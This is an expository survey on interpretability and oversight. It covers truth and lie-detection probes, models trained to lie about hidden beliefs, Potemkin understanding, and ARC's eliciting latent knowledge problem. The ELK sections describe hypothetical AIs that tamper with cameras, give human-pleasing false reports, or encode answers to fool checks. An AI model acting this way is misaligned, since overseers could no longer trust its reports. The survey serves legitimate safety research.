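These probes may still depend partly on vocabulary. Ambitious passages probably contain words such as "aim" and "million" more often, and later layers can pass information about those words to the last token. The result at the embedding layer doesn't rule this out, because the probe there used only one token. GPT-4o also wrote and labelled the examples, so each probe learned how GPT-4o applied the researchers' definition.

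### Which concept includes which

Mathematics allows a stricter test because definitions settle how its concepts relate. A group is a set with a rule for combining its elements, and an abelian group is one where the order of combination doesn't matter. Every abelian group is therefore a group, but some groups are not abelian. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) tested whether concept vectors, a simpler relative of probes, capture such relations.

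A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each of 201 mathematical concepts. If μ_c is a model's average activation at the end of the texts about concept c, and μ̄ is the average over all concepts, the concept vector is

v_c = μ_c − μ̄.

The projection of a text's activations on this vector gives the text a score for the concept. Gangloff then measured how strongly texts about one concept score on another, relative to texts about that other concept:

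r(c → c′) = (average score of texts about c on v_c′) / (average score of texts about c′ on v_c′).

A text about abelian groups is also about groups, but the reverse is usually not true. So the ratio r(abelian group → group) should be larger than r(group → abelian group). Across 520 such pairs and four models, the ratio was larger in the expected direction only 54% to 59% of the time, and every confidence interval included 50%. The vectors did, however, reflect how closely two concepts are related. In one model, the ratio averaged 0.42 for concepts three steps apart in the chain of definitions and 0.26 for those five steps apart.

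The formula suggests why direction is hard to capture. Apart from a correction that keeps a text from contributing to the vector that scores it,

r(c → c′) = (v_c · v_c′) / ‖v_c′‖².

The numerator is the same in both directions, so the two ratios can differ only because one vector is longer than the other.

Simple word statistics from the same texts captured closeness at least as well as the concept vectors did. After Gangloff removed the part of the vectors' results that word statistics could explain, the ratio no longer fell with distance. Word statistics were also better at telling texts about a concept from other texts.

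The models nevertheless encode more than their concept vectors show. Gangloff trained an ordinary probe to judge statements such as "x is a c" and tested it on structures left out of training. The hardest false statements were near misses, such as calling S₃, the group of ways to reorder three objects, abelian. The probe scored about 0.85 at separating near misses from true statements in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect; the same probe trained on word counts scored 0.20. But the concept vector for "abelian group" gave higher scores to texts about S₃ than to texts about the integers, which do form an abelian group.

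A different average recovers some of the missing information. Gangloff asked the model whether objects belong to a structure, recorded activations at each object's name, and subtracted the average for objects that don't belong from the average for those that do. The resulting direction separated members from non-members with a score of 0.82 to 0.89 on questions, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for the original vector. The loss therefore came from researchers' usual choices of which texts to average, where in the text to read the activations, and what to subtract when building a concept vector.

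### Probes for truth and lies

A probe that reliably detected lies would help an overseer who can't check a model's claims independently. Researchers usually evaluate such probes by AUROC, the probability that a random true answer gets a higher truth score than a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

A probe's success on new topics can be misleading. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe trained on lies about one of three subjects (geography, science or history) that scored a perfect 1.0 on the other two. Each subject had only 12 facts, and *Rift* cautions that the probe may have learned the template the lies shared.

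In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used more varied material: statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these types generalised well to the others, but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In one, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement violates the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

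Probes trained on all types of truth together scored high on every type, so a general direction separates truth from lies. Narrower directions also exist. When Ying and colleagues erased the information that predicts one type of truth, probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own type, but they generalised to some types and failed on others.

They also shifted a smaller Llama model's activations along these directions while it processed factual questions. Most of the narrow directions slightly increased its preference for the correct answer, while the general direction slightly reduced it. One explanation they offer is that the probe builds the general direction by combining narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones affect the model's answers. But the general direction covered flattery as well as factual lies, so a purely factual test put it at a disadvantage.

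Wording also affects how well probes perform. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best single probe improved on the baseline by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised the improvement to 0.108, which is an upper limit for an overseer who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect.

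### When truth and obedience come apart

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test for correlated concepts. They asked three models factual questions, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of a conspiracy theorist, medieval physician or other character with false beliefs. This gave 8,916 answers. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, even if it fits the character's beliefs. Not everyone would call that lying, but the user gets the same false information either way.

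In the basic version, every false answer follows a character's prompt and every true answer follows the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt. Three further tests set truth against another concept:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the false answer is the more probable one.
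- **Persona belief:** the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief but may or may not express it.
- **Compliance:** the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the right one breaks it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answers "[11]" or "(13)".

The table gives AUROC for several probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training examples | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
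|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Statements after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given information | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Chat statements plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

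The first two rows show how much the chat format matters. On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, as in the example with t + 9c, and the exception ranked every pair backwards on another test. Such a probe would be harmful as an overseer because, if a developer rewarded a model for high truth scores, wrong answers in the correct format would get more reward than right answers in the wrong format. The training would then reinforce obedience rather than the honesty the developer intended.

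The last row is the researchers' own probe. Some of its training examples include an instruction to give the wrong answer, which separates truth from obedience and likelihood, so its perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising. Its scores on the character test, at least 0.90 in all three models, are better evidence. Other correlated concepts probably remain, however. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

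### Lies that come from training

A prompt that tells a model to lie may leave traces that a probe can detect, but an overseer would worry more about a model that learned to lie in training. To test a probe on such a model, researchers need one that verifiably believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found little evidence that existing test models do. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may only have learned to say it.

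They trained 13 new models that reveal the hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One model assumes the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but when asked, says it doesn't know the user's gender.

On prompted lies, two activation probes and a classifier based on answer probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers. On the new models, this fell to 0.50 to 0.65. The best of the three was a probe trained on the model's response to "Did you lie?". A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but partly because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

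These scores are too low for routine monitoring. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 65% of lies and 65% of honest answers, and that 100 of 10,000 answers are lies. It catches 65 lies and raises 3,465 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may still help as one auditing tool among several but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

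### When a probe fails

If a probe succeeds on fair test data, the activations contain information about the label, but that information may also be present when a probe fails. A linear probe can miss a concept that is encoded nonlinearly, and any probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer, token or training examples. In the results above, for example, concept vectors didn't capture which objects belong to a structure, but another probe did. Probes trained on factual truth also missed flattering lies that a probe trained on every type of example detected.

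A probe can also fail because it has too few examples or because the concept has no sharp boundary. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, illustrate the difference with olives. Only about 60% of people call an olive a fruit, because the concept is vague. Someone who sees an olive in a martini glass and hears that it is a "blicket" may also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is one, but more examples would settle the matter. An ordinary probe can output the same probability in both cases. GPP considers many classifiers that fit the examples and measures separately how vague the label is and how much evidence supports the estimate. It estimated with high confidence that an olive has a 57% chance of being a fruit, while its estimate for blickets had low confidence.

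A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe, trained on these examples, could not find the concept in these activations. The concept is more likely to be absent if more flexible probes trained on varied examples also fail and the model can't use the concept in its behaviour. A lack of warnings from a lie detector is evidence of honesty only if the detector has caught similar lies before.

### Examinations and "Potemkin" understanding

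Examiners also use a small amount of evidence to infer whether a candidate has a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this inference can fail when the candidate is a model.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" describes an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible example as valid or invalid, with f* as the correct one. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the many possible ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a small "keystone" set of questions that nobody with a human misunderstanding would answer entirely correctly. Any person who passes must have the interpretation f*.

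This guarantee covers only human interpretations. A model might count syllables correctly in the examiner's poems but miscount them in poems with unusual words. It would pass the test without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the legend. They conclude that human tests are valid for models if models can misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do.

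"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had the definition right, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% when asked to edit one. They also misclassified about 27% of examples, where guessing would get half wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

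The models might have had a consistent but unusual version of each concept. To check, the researchers asked each model to write an example or a non-example and later asked it to classify its own text. The answers conflicted about 11% of the time on average, and about 30% of the time for the two least consistent models. At least some of the failures therefore came from inconsistency.

One objection is that a definition is weak evidence of understanding even in people, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that models' later performance was only modestly better when they also had to get several classifications right first. Another objection is that people might fail the same tasks. They respond with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they don't measure how often people fail,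 so it is unclear how much of the 40% is specific to models.

The formal definition is also strict, because a single wrong answer makes f different from f*, and even people who understand rhyme sometimes make mistakes. The condition in the conclusion is sufficient but not necessary. A test remains valid when models misunderstand in inhuman ways, as long as the models that do so fail it. The tested models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are far behind those of late 2026, so the rates are out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

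Models encode some information about human misunderstandings. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, trained probes on six small models to identify which of 23 misconceptions lay behind a wrong answer to a school maths question. The probes were right 41% to 47% of the time, compared with 9.6% for always choosing the most common misconception. They did almost as well when the model had seen the question but not the wrong answer. The probes may partly be detecting a correlated concept, the type of question, since certain types tend to produce certain mistakes. The result also covers only errors that students make, and a model could encode all of them and still misunderstand the same topic in a way that no student does.

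## The problem of translating a model's knowledge into human terms

A probe tests for one concept that a researcher has chosen and labelled. An overseer who wanted to ask a model about anything it has learned would need a general translation from the model's ontology (the entities, properties and relations in which it describes the world) into a human one. In an early version of this problem, an agent has to translate its own goal when it changes how it describes the world.

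### An agent that replaces its ontology

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer fundamental or clearly defined, and its new description of the world may not include them. The goal then no longer has a clear meaning, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

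The agent could avoid the crisis if its goal concerned only its sensor readings, which keep the same form whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about the world outside it, and an agent that values a signal may manipulate it.

De Blanc's alternative applies to worlds with a finite number of states. Each state produces an observation, and each action leads to a new state, possibly with some randomness. The goal is a utility function U, which gives every state in the old ontology a number. De Blanc looks for a map m from new states to old ones and gives each new state x the utility

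U′(x) = U(m(x)).

The map can be probabilistic. If it sends x to one old state with probability 0.6 and to another with probability 0.4, the new utility of x is the average of those two states' old utilities, weighted by the probabilities.

A good map preserves the effects of actions. To test this, de Blanc adds a second map n from old states to new ones. One can translate a new state into old terms with m, apply an action there and translate the result back with n. This should give the same prediction as applying the action in the new ontology directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. Let T₀ and T₁ be the tables of where an action leads in the old and new ontologies, and A₀ and A₁ the tables of what the agent observes in each state. The method chooses m and n to minimise

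KL(T₁ ‖ n T₀ m) + KL(T₀ ‖ m T₁ n) + KL(A₁ ‖ A₀ m) + KL(A₀ ‖ A₁ n),

where the first two terms are summed over all actions and each product applies its rightmost table first.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten computer searches found this map:

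| New square | Old square | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as its designers would hope. But the two corridors have different lengths, so no map can preserve every effect. A step to the right from square 3 always leads to square 4, yet predicting that step through the old ontology gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36 and square 5 a probability of 0.50. The goal can also lose precision. If the agent had wanted to stand on the old square 2, the new square 2 would have a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5.

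De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and the search would take too much computation for a large ontology.

### Objections to the map

Suppose an agent wants to get as far along a line as possible. Its old ontology has positions 0 to 9, with utility U equal to the position, and it discovers that each position is really ten smaller ones. If every new position maps to the old one that contains it, positions 70 to 79 all have utility 7, so the agent has no reason to move from 70 to 79. A utility that rose steadily would seem closer to the original goal, but the old ontology doesn't specify one, so the designer would have to add a preference for smoothness. An uncertain map can produce gradual changes in utility, as in the middle of the corridor, but de Blanc's method isn't designed to produce them.

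An agent may also not need to search for a map, because the evidence that persuades it to adopt a new theory often shows how that theory relates to the old one. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for combining velocities, so a physicist who adopted it did not have to guess what the old velocities corresponded to.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) raises a more serious problem, which is that if someone tampers with the sensors so that one state looks like another, the best map treats the two as the same. Suppose the new ontology contains both the real corridor and a perfect simulation of it, which the agent can enter without noticing. Each simulated square produces the same observations as a real one and responds to actions in the same way, so the map sends both to the same square in the old ontology. The agent would therefore value the right-hand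 end of the simulation as much as the right-hand end of the real corridor, where its designers wanted it to be.

### The guarded diamond

In their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its main component is a predictor, which takes the first part of a video from the vault's camera and a list of possible actions, and predicts the rest. The AI searches many lists of actions for one whose predicted video looks good to people.

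Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false image, and the video would still look perfect. But the predictor could hardly predict that video correctly unless its internal state reflected the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting a model to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

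They start by giving the predictor a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People answer these questions for situations they understand, and training adjusts the reporter to match their answers.

Two different reporters would do equally well. The direct translator converts the predictor's state into human terms. Suppose the predictor has a variable for every point in space that records what is there, while a person considers only whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks which of the three descriptions applies. The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor's state and works out what a person would conclude from them.

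Here z is the predictor's state, o(z) is the video and actions it contains, D(z) is the direct translator's answer and H(o(z)) is the human simulator's. The label comes from a person who sees the video and actions, so it equals H(o(z)). If the person is right, it also equals D(z). Both reporters therefore have zero loss on every correctly labelled example. D(z) and H(o(z)) differ only where someone looking at the video would be wrong.

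The argument that this is a problem has five steps:

1. To predict the video well, the predictor has to represent some events that people can't detect from the video and actions.
2. People can supply reliable labels only for situations they understand.
3. In those situations, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers.
4. Nothing else in the training guarantees that it will favour the direct translator.
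5. Training may therefore produce the human simulator, whose answers are wrong in the cases where people most need help.

The first step can fail if the predictor isn't very good. A predictor that doesn't predict the theft has no knowledge of it to report, and ELK doesn't cover that kind of error. The second step is, if anything, too generous to the direct translator. If labellers get 10 of 10,000 answers wrong, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator disagrees with 10, so training favors the human simulator. The third step follows from the definitions. Most of the debate is about the fourth step, because a developer could change the labels or add a preference for certain kinds of reporter.

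Christiano and colleagues consider it unclear which of the two reporters ordinary training would produce. If it produced the human simulator, the reporter would offer no protection, because it would approve any plan whose video could fool a person. The search for good-looking plans would then select for successful tampering.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for clear failures instead of formally defining "knowledge". In a clear failure, the question has an obvious answer, the model can understand the question, and the model misreports a fact that helped it make its prediction. Harder cases, such as whether a ship is still the same ship after someone has replaced every plank, don't count against a method.

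### Better labels

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tests ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible situation where that strategy would produce a bad reporter. The breaker doesn't have to show that the situation is likely. In early 2022 ARC invited outside proposals. It received 197 and awarded $274,000 in prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*.

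An obvious strategy is to collect labels from someone who knows more than the viewer of the video. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the other labellers and then record what happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, but the viewer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The direct translator then gets the answer right, unlike a reporter that imitates the viewer.

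The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. It still fails if the AI exploits a physical effect that no person understands, because no check that relies on human concepts would reveal the effect.

AI assistants could help people learn about such effects, but this may take too much compute. Gradient descent might find a network that predicts the vault accurately long before people and their assistants could explain why its predictions work. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a future model that can explain how each protein folds might take much more compute to train than one that only predicts the folds. They want a method that adds only a little to the compute needed to train the predictor, so they can't assume that human understanding will keep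 up.

### Simpler and faster reporters

Labels alone may not separate the two reporters, so other strategies favour reporters with certain properties, such as simplicity. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas the direct translator only has to locate human concepts in the predictor. A penalty on complexity might therefore favour the direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are on in each large block, and think in terms of objects that move and collide. The direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells for each type of object, while the human simulator needs only the rules by which people expect the objects to behave. Suppose there are ten types of object, a pattern takes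 one bit per cell, and the human simulator takes 50,000 bits. If each object has 1,000 cells, the direct translator is simpler, at 10,000 bits. If each has 10,000 cells, the direct translator takes 100,000 bits, and the penalty favours the human simulator.

A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness, because a large predictor can take a long time to translate. A more refined version penalises the total computation behind an answer, so the order of the predictor's calculations matters. If the predictor calculates that a robber takes the diamond before it calculates the rest of the video, the direct translator can answer early, while the human simulator has to wait for the video. The penalty should then favour the direct translator's honest answers.

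But sometimes the predictor can determine what people will believe before it determines what is true. Suppose a robber first hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. As soon as the camera is hacked, a reporter can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that answers "yes, it's safe" at that point is faster than one that waits until the predictor has determined whether the diamond is stolen.

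### Rewarding variable answers

Two situations can produce identical videos even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera and taken it in the other. The human simulator gives the same answer in both situations, while the direct translator gives different answers. Several entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary, or whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's state.

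A reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that determines a series of apparently random choices. The reporter works out what a person would consider possible after seeing the video, then uses the seed to pick one of those possibilities. Suppose a person would give the diamond a 95% chance of being safe, and thieves have taken it in 5% of the situations that produce this video. The direct translator says the diamond is not safe in that 5%. The random-seed reporter also says this 5% of the time, so its answers vary just as much, but they are unrelated to the thefts. It reports the diamond as safe in 95% of the cases where it is gone. On the training questions, where people are almost certain of the answer, it still matches nearly every label.

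A stronger proposal rewards the reporter for answers that help a second AI guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers might not help, because a second AI with limited computing power couldn't work out the seed.

The reporter can still cheat by using its answers as a code. Suppose people are unsure about 20 yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to each is "yes" 90% of the time, independently of the others. Honest answers carry about 0.47 bits each, or 9.4 bits in total. Answers chosen without regard to the truth can carry 20 bits, so a dishonest reporter can give the second AI more information about the predictor's state. Requiring the answers to fit together makes this harder, but some facts have few connections to anything else. The Alignment Research Center gives events on the far side of the Moon as an example. Where people suspect tampering, many nearby details are just as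 unconstrained.

### Checking whether the answers fit together

Comparing a reporter's answers across many situations can reveal a pattern even when each situation looks normal on its own. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, certain plans contain an innocent-looking step that often corrupts the camera's memory. The predictor gives these plans a 49% chance of successful tampering and a 1% chance of actually protecting the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't understand the step and would have given each outcome a 1% chance, so when the diamond looks safe, they consider tampering and real protection equally likely.

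The human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a safe diamond in about 25%, with hardly any overlap. If the two were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. They have this strong negative correlation because either one is enough to explain what people see, which makes the other unnecessary. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a safe diamond in 1%, without the unusual correlation. A penalty on such correlations would favour the direct translator.

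A bad reporter could learn to adjust its answers until the correlation disappeared. It would need to identify where people's expectations differ from the predictor's, which could take a lot of computation, but a model only slightly better than the human one might be enough to find the most important differences. Christiano and colleagues don't consider this reply conclusive, and think a better consistency check might make honest reporting the option that takes the least computation.

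The next table lists two more strategies from the prize results, followed by two from the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*.

| Strategy | Why it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers | If a thief puts up a fake screen slightly faster each time, the human simulator's answer flips when the camera first misses it | The predictor may store facts as sentences, so that adding "not" is a small change to its state but a large change in the world |
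| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Each direct translator needs only a small update | A predictor may develop a new way of predicting that requires a new translation from the beginning |
| Show labellers extra sensors that the predictor doesn't have to predict | Tampering that fools one camera may show up elsewhere | The human simulator can learn to predict the extra sensors too |
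| Compare plans with similar ones that lead to visible tampering | Hidden and visible tampering may begin in the same way | Any small change to the plan may prevent tampering altogether, so there is nothing similar to see |

### When there is no short translation

In most of these counterexamples, honest translation is harder than imitating a person. How much harder depends on how different the two ontologies are. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the most difficult case, in which the predictor has far more variables than the human view of the world and a single human concept depends on a fixed share of them. With 10¹³ variables and a share of 1%, the direct translator has to read 100 billion variables to answer one question. A larger predictor makes the direct translator's task harder but doesn't change the human simulator's.

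A short description of the predictor doesn't guarantee a short translation either. The rules of the Game of Life fit in a few lines, but they don't include gliders or other objects, so a translator has to specify those separately. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the model's representations are neither more detailed nor more general than human concepts and may not resemble concepts at all.

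Some human concepts may also be mistaken. Suppose people believe that "miasma", or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party and the AI answers "miasma", the word could refer to whatever really connects the cases. But if someone poisoned the guests, that answer would be wrong, even though the pattern of illness looks the same. Christiano and colleagues would not count an error about miasma as a clear failure, because the concept is usually too vague to determine the right answer.

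A second difficulty is that many rules for translating the model's knowledge can fit the same labels. For example, a predictor with four on/off variables has 16 possible states. If people have labelled 10 of them, each of the other six can be "yes" or "no", so 2⁶ = 64 rules agree with every label. Most of these rules are strange, and a preference for simple rules would eliminate them. But "the diamond is there" and "the diamond looks as if it is there" are both fairly simple, and the preference may favour the second.

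### Reporters that choose their own dictionary

Requiring the reporter to translate honestly may not even help. In mathematical logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what its words refer to. Training gives the reporter a set of human answers and a network full of unlabelled numbers, and rewards any interpretation of those numbers that makes the answers true.

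Suppose a labeller sees a convincing fake and writes "the diamond is on the pedestal". A reporter can make this true by using "diamond" to mean "a diamond or anything that would look like one on camera". By its own definitions, the reporter never makes a false statement, yet its answers are the same as the human simulator's. The definitions could be much stranger, since logicians have general methods for constructing an interpretation that makes any consistent set of sentences true, and a large network provides plenty of material for one. Someone translating between two human languages can ask a speaker of either whether the result is right, but the predictor gives no signal that a translation is bad.

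More labels eliminate some of these dictionaries. So do rules about how the words relate to one another, but different things can have the same structure. An unlabeled diagram of planets around a star could also depict a simple model of an atom.

One response is to train the reporter on the work of interpretability researchers, so that it learns to base its answers on how the predictor works. These researchers could also follow a network through training and record when it first represents diamonds, much as the history of a name helps explain what it refers to. Christiano and colleagues reply that such researchers face the same problem. Researchers can examine a concept that corresponds to a single neuron by studying that neuron and its connections. But if the concept is a complicated function of the whole network, they need a rule for choosing the correct interpretation from many, and that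 rule would be close to a solution to ELK.

### Could a small dataset be enough?

According to a more general argument, no automatic method could solve the problem with a guarantee of safety. Suppose a method learns a concept from a limited set of easy cases, never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. One can then add that case to the training data and run the method again. If the easy set leaves out 300 cases whose true answer is "yes", and the method always finds at least one more, it will find them all within 300 rounds and so learn the complete concept from a narrow set of examples.

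According to the argument, this is implausible because extending a concept to unfamiliar cases can depend on what people care about. Suppose an operation turns a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs work perfectly, but it can't digest any food on Earth, so it will starve. Most owners would say the dog isn't healthy, but they wouldn't mind if someone did the same to a diamond. A method would need some information about why people value dogs and diamonds to get both cases right, or to recognise the dog as a case where it should stop. Yet the training data contained only simple factual questions, so it is unclear where this information would come from.

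Critics reply that the first condition makes sense only for cases with a clear answer. If the diamond is ground to dust, there may be no fact about whether "the diamond" is still in the vault. The method doesn't have to decide such cases if the condition excludes them. Including them requires a much stronger assumption about the method, which makes the strong conclusion unsurprising. A reporter could also answer "unclear", and the AI could then choose a plan that clearly keeps the diamond safe.

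This reply does not explain how the reporter would recognise an unclear case. An owner who has never heard of mirror-image molecules would think the dog's health was an ordinary question. People can reduce the risk by asking more questions, such as whether the dog will be able to eat, but they have to think of those questions themselves.

The repetition can also fail, because the predictor that helped with one new case may not have calculated anything that helps with the next. The argument assumes that one can always train another predictor that has calculated something useful, and nobody has proved this. The labels also don't have to supply all the information, because the predictor has learned from far more data than the labellers provide. If that data includes people and their pets, the predictor's internal state may contain a good deal about what people value, and the labels would only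 have to identify the right part of it. The argument is a good reason to doubt a guarantee that covers every imaginable case, but it doesn't show that a reporter can't detect an ordinary theft.

### How realistic is the worst case?

ARC's method can make the problem look harder than it is, because a strategy fails as soon as someone can describe a single situation that defeats it. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that such situations may never arise in practice, and in its post on further counterexamples it claims only that the failures are possible. The Game of Life example needs objects made of enormous numbers of cells and people who can't see any of them. Real models learn largely from human text and images, so they may represent diamonds and cameras in ways that are easy to translate. (Some evidence suggests that different networks develop similar representations as they improve.)

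Christiano and colleagues describe two reasons people give for optimism. The first is that training on easy questions may simply produce honest answers to hard ones. The second is that people may need only weaker AI systems, whose work they can still check in small pieces, to solve the problem before building stronger ones. The experiments with truth probes partly support the first reason, since some probes transferred well to new kinds of statement, but others tracked obedience instead of truth.

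One argument for studying the worst case is that a method could work on today's models and then fail suddenly on models that understand more than their overseers. People might not notice the failure if its main symptom is a false but convincing answer. Testing an idea on paper also takes much less time than building it. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

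For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggested training many reporters in different ways and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. If each of ten reporters had an independent 20% chance of being a direct translator, the chance of having at least one would be 89%. But the chances are unlikely to be independent. If human simulation is easier for the same reason in every training run, all ten may be human simulators.

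ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations of what networks do and hopes to use them to detect misaligned behaviour. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls this an ambitious bet on the core difficulties of alignment and is excited about its chances. The approach partly resembles the 2021 report's idea of examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's own variables are, while a human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that people would accept.

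*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises doubts about whether this can work. A useful explanation would have to cover a model's secret scheming even when the scheming contributes nothing to the model's measured performance, without also covering every other detail that contributes nothing. It is unclear how a method could distinguish the scheming from those other details in advance. In a later comment, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that ARC had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

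Researchers at other organisations also treat the problem as unusually hard to measure. In a 2026 post about automating alignment research, Anthropic chose to study failures such as deception, which have public benchmarks, and gave eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. On such tasks, an automated researcher could propose a method that doesn't work, and the people checking it might not notice.

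## Attempts to translate between representations

No known method guarantees an honest reporter, but researchers have built partial translators that work on real models. Some convert one model's representations into another's, some teach people a model's concepts, and some describe a model's activations in words.

### Do large models converge?

Translation would be easier if capable systems ended up with similar representations. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even if they have different architectures and training data, or if one processes images and another text. The proposed reason is that they are all approaching the same statistical model of the world.

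To test this, researchers give two models the same inputs and compare how each model arranges them. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the similarity between every pair of inputs. If K_ij is the similarity of inputs i and j in one model, L_ij is their similarity in the other, and both models' activations are centred on zero, then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²).

Another measure finds each input's nearest neighbours in both models and reports the share they have in common.

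The two measures can give very different results. Suppose both models place "cat" beside "lion", "car" beside "lorry" and "oak" beside "pine", with the three pairs evenly spaced along a line, but one model puts the trees in the middle and the other puts the vehicles there. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the nearest-neighbour overlap is 100%, but CKA is about 0.25.

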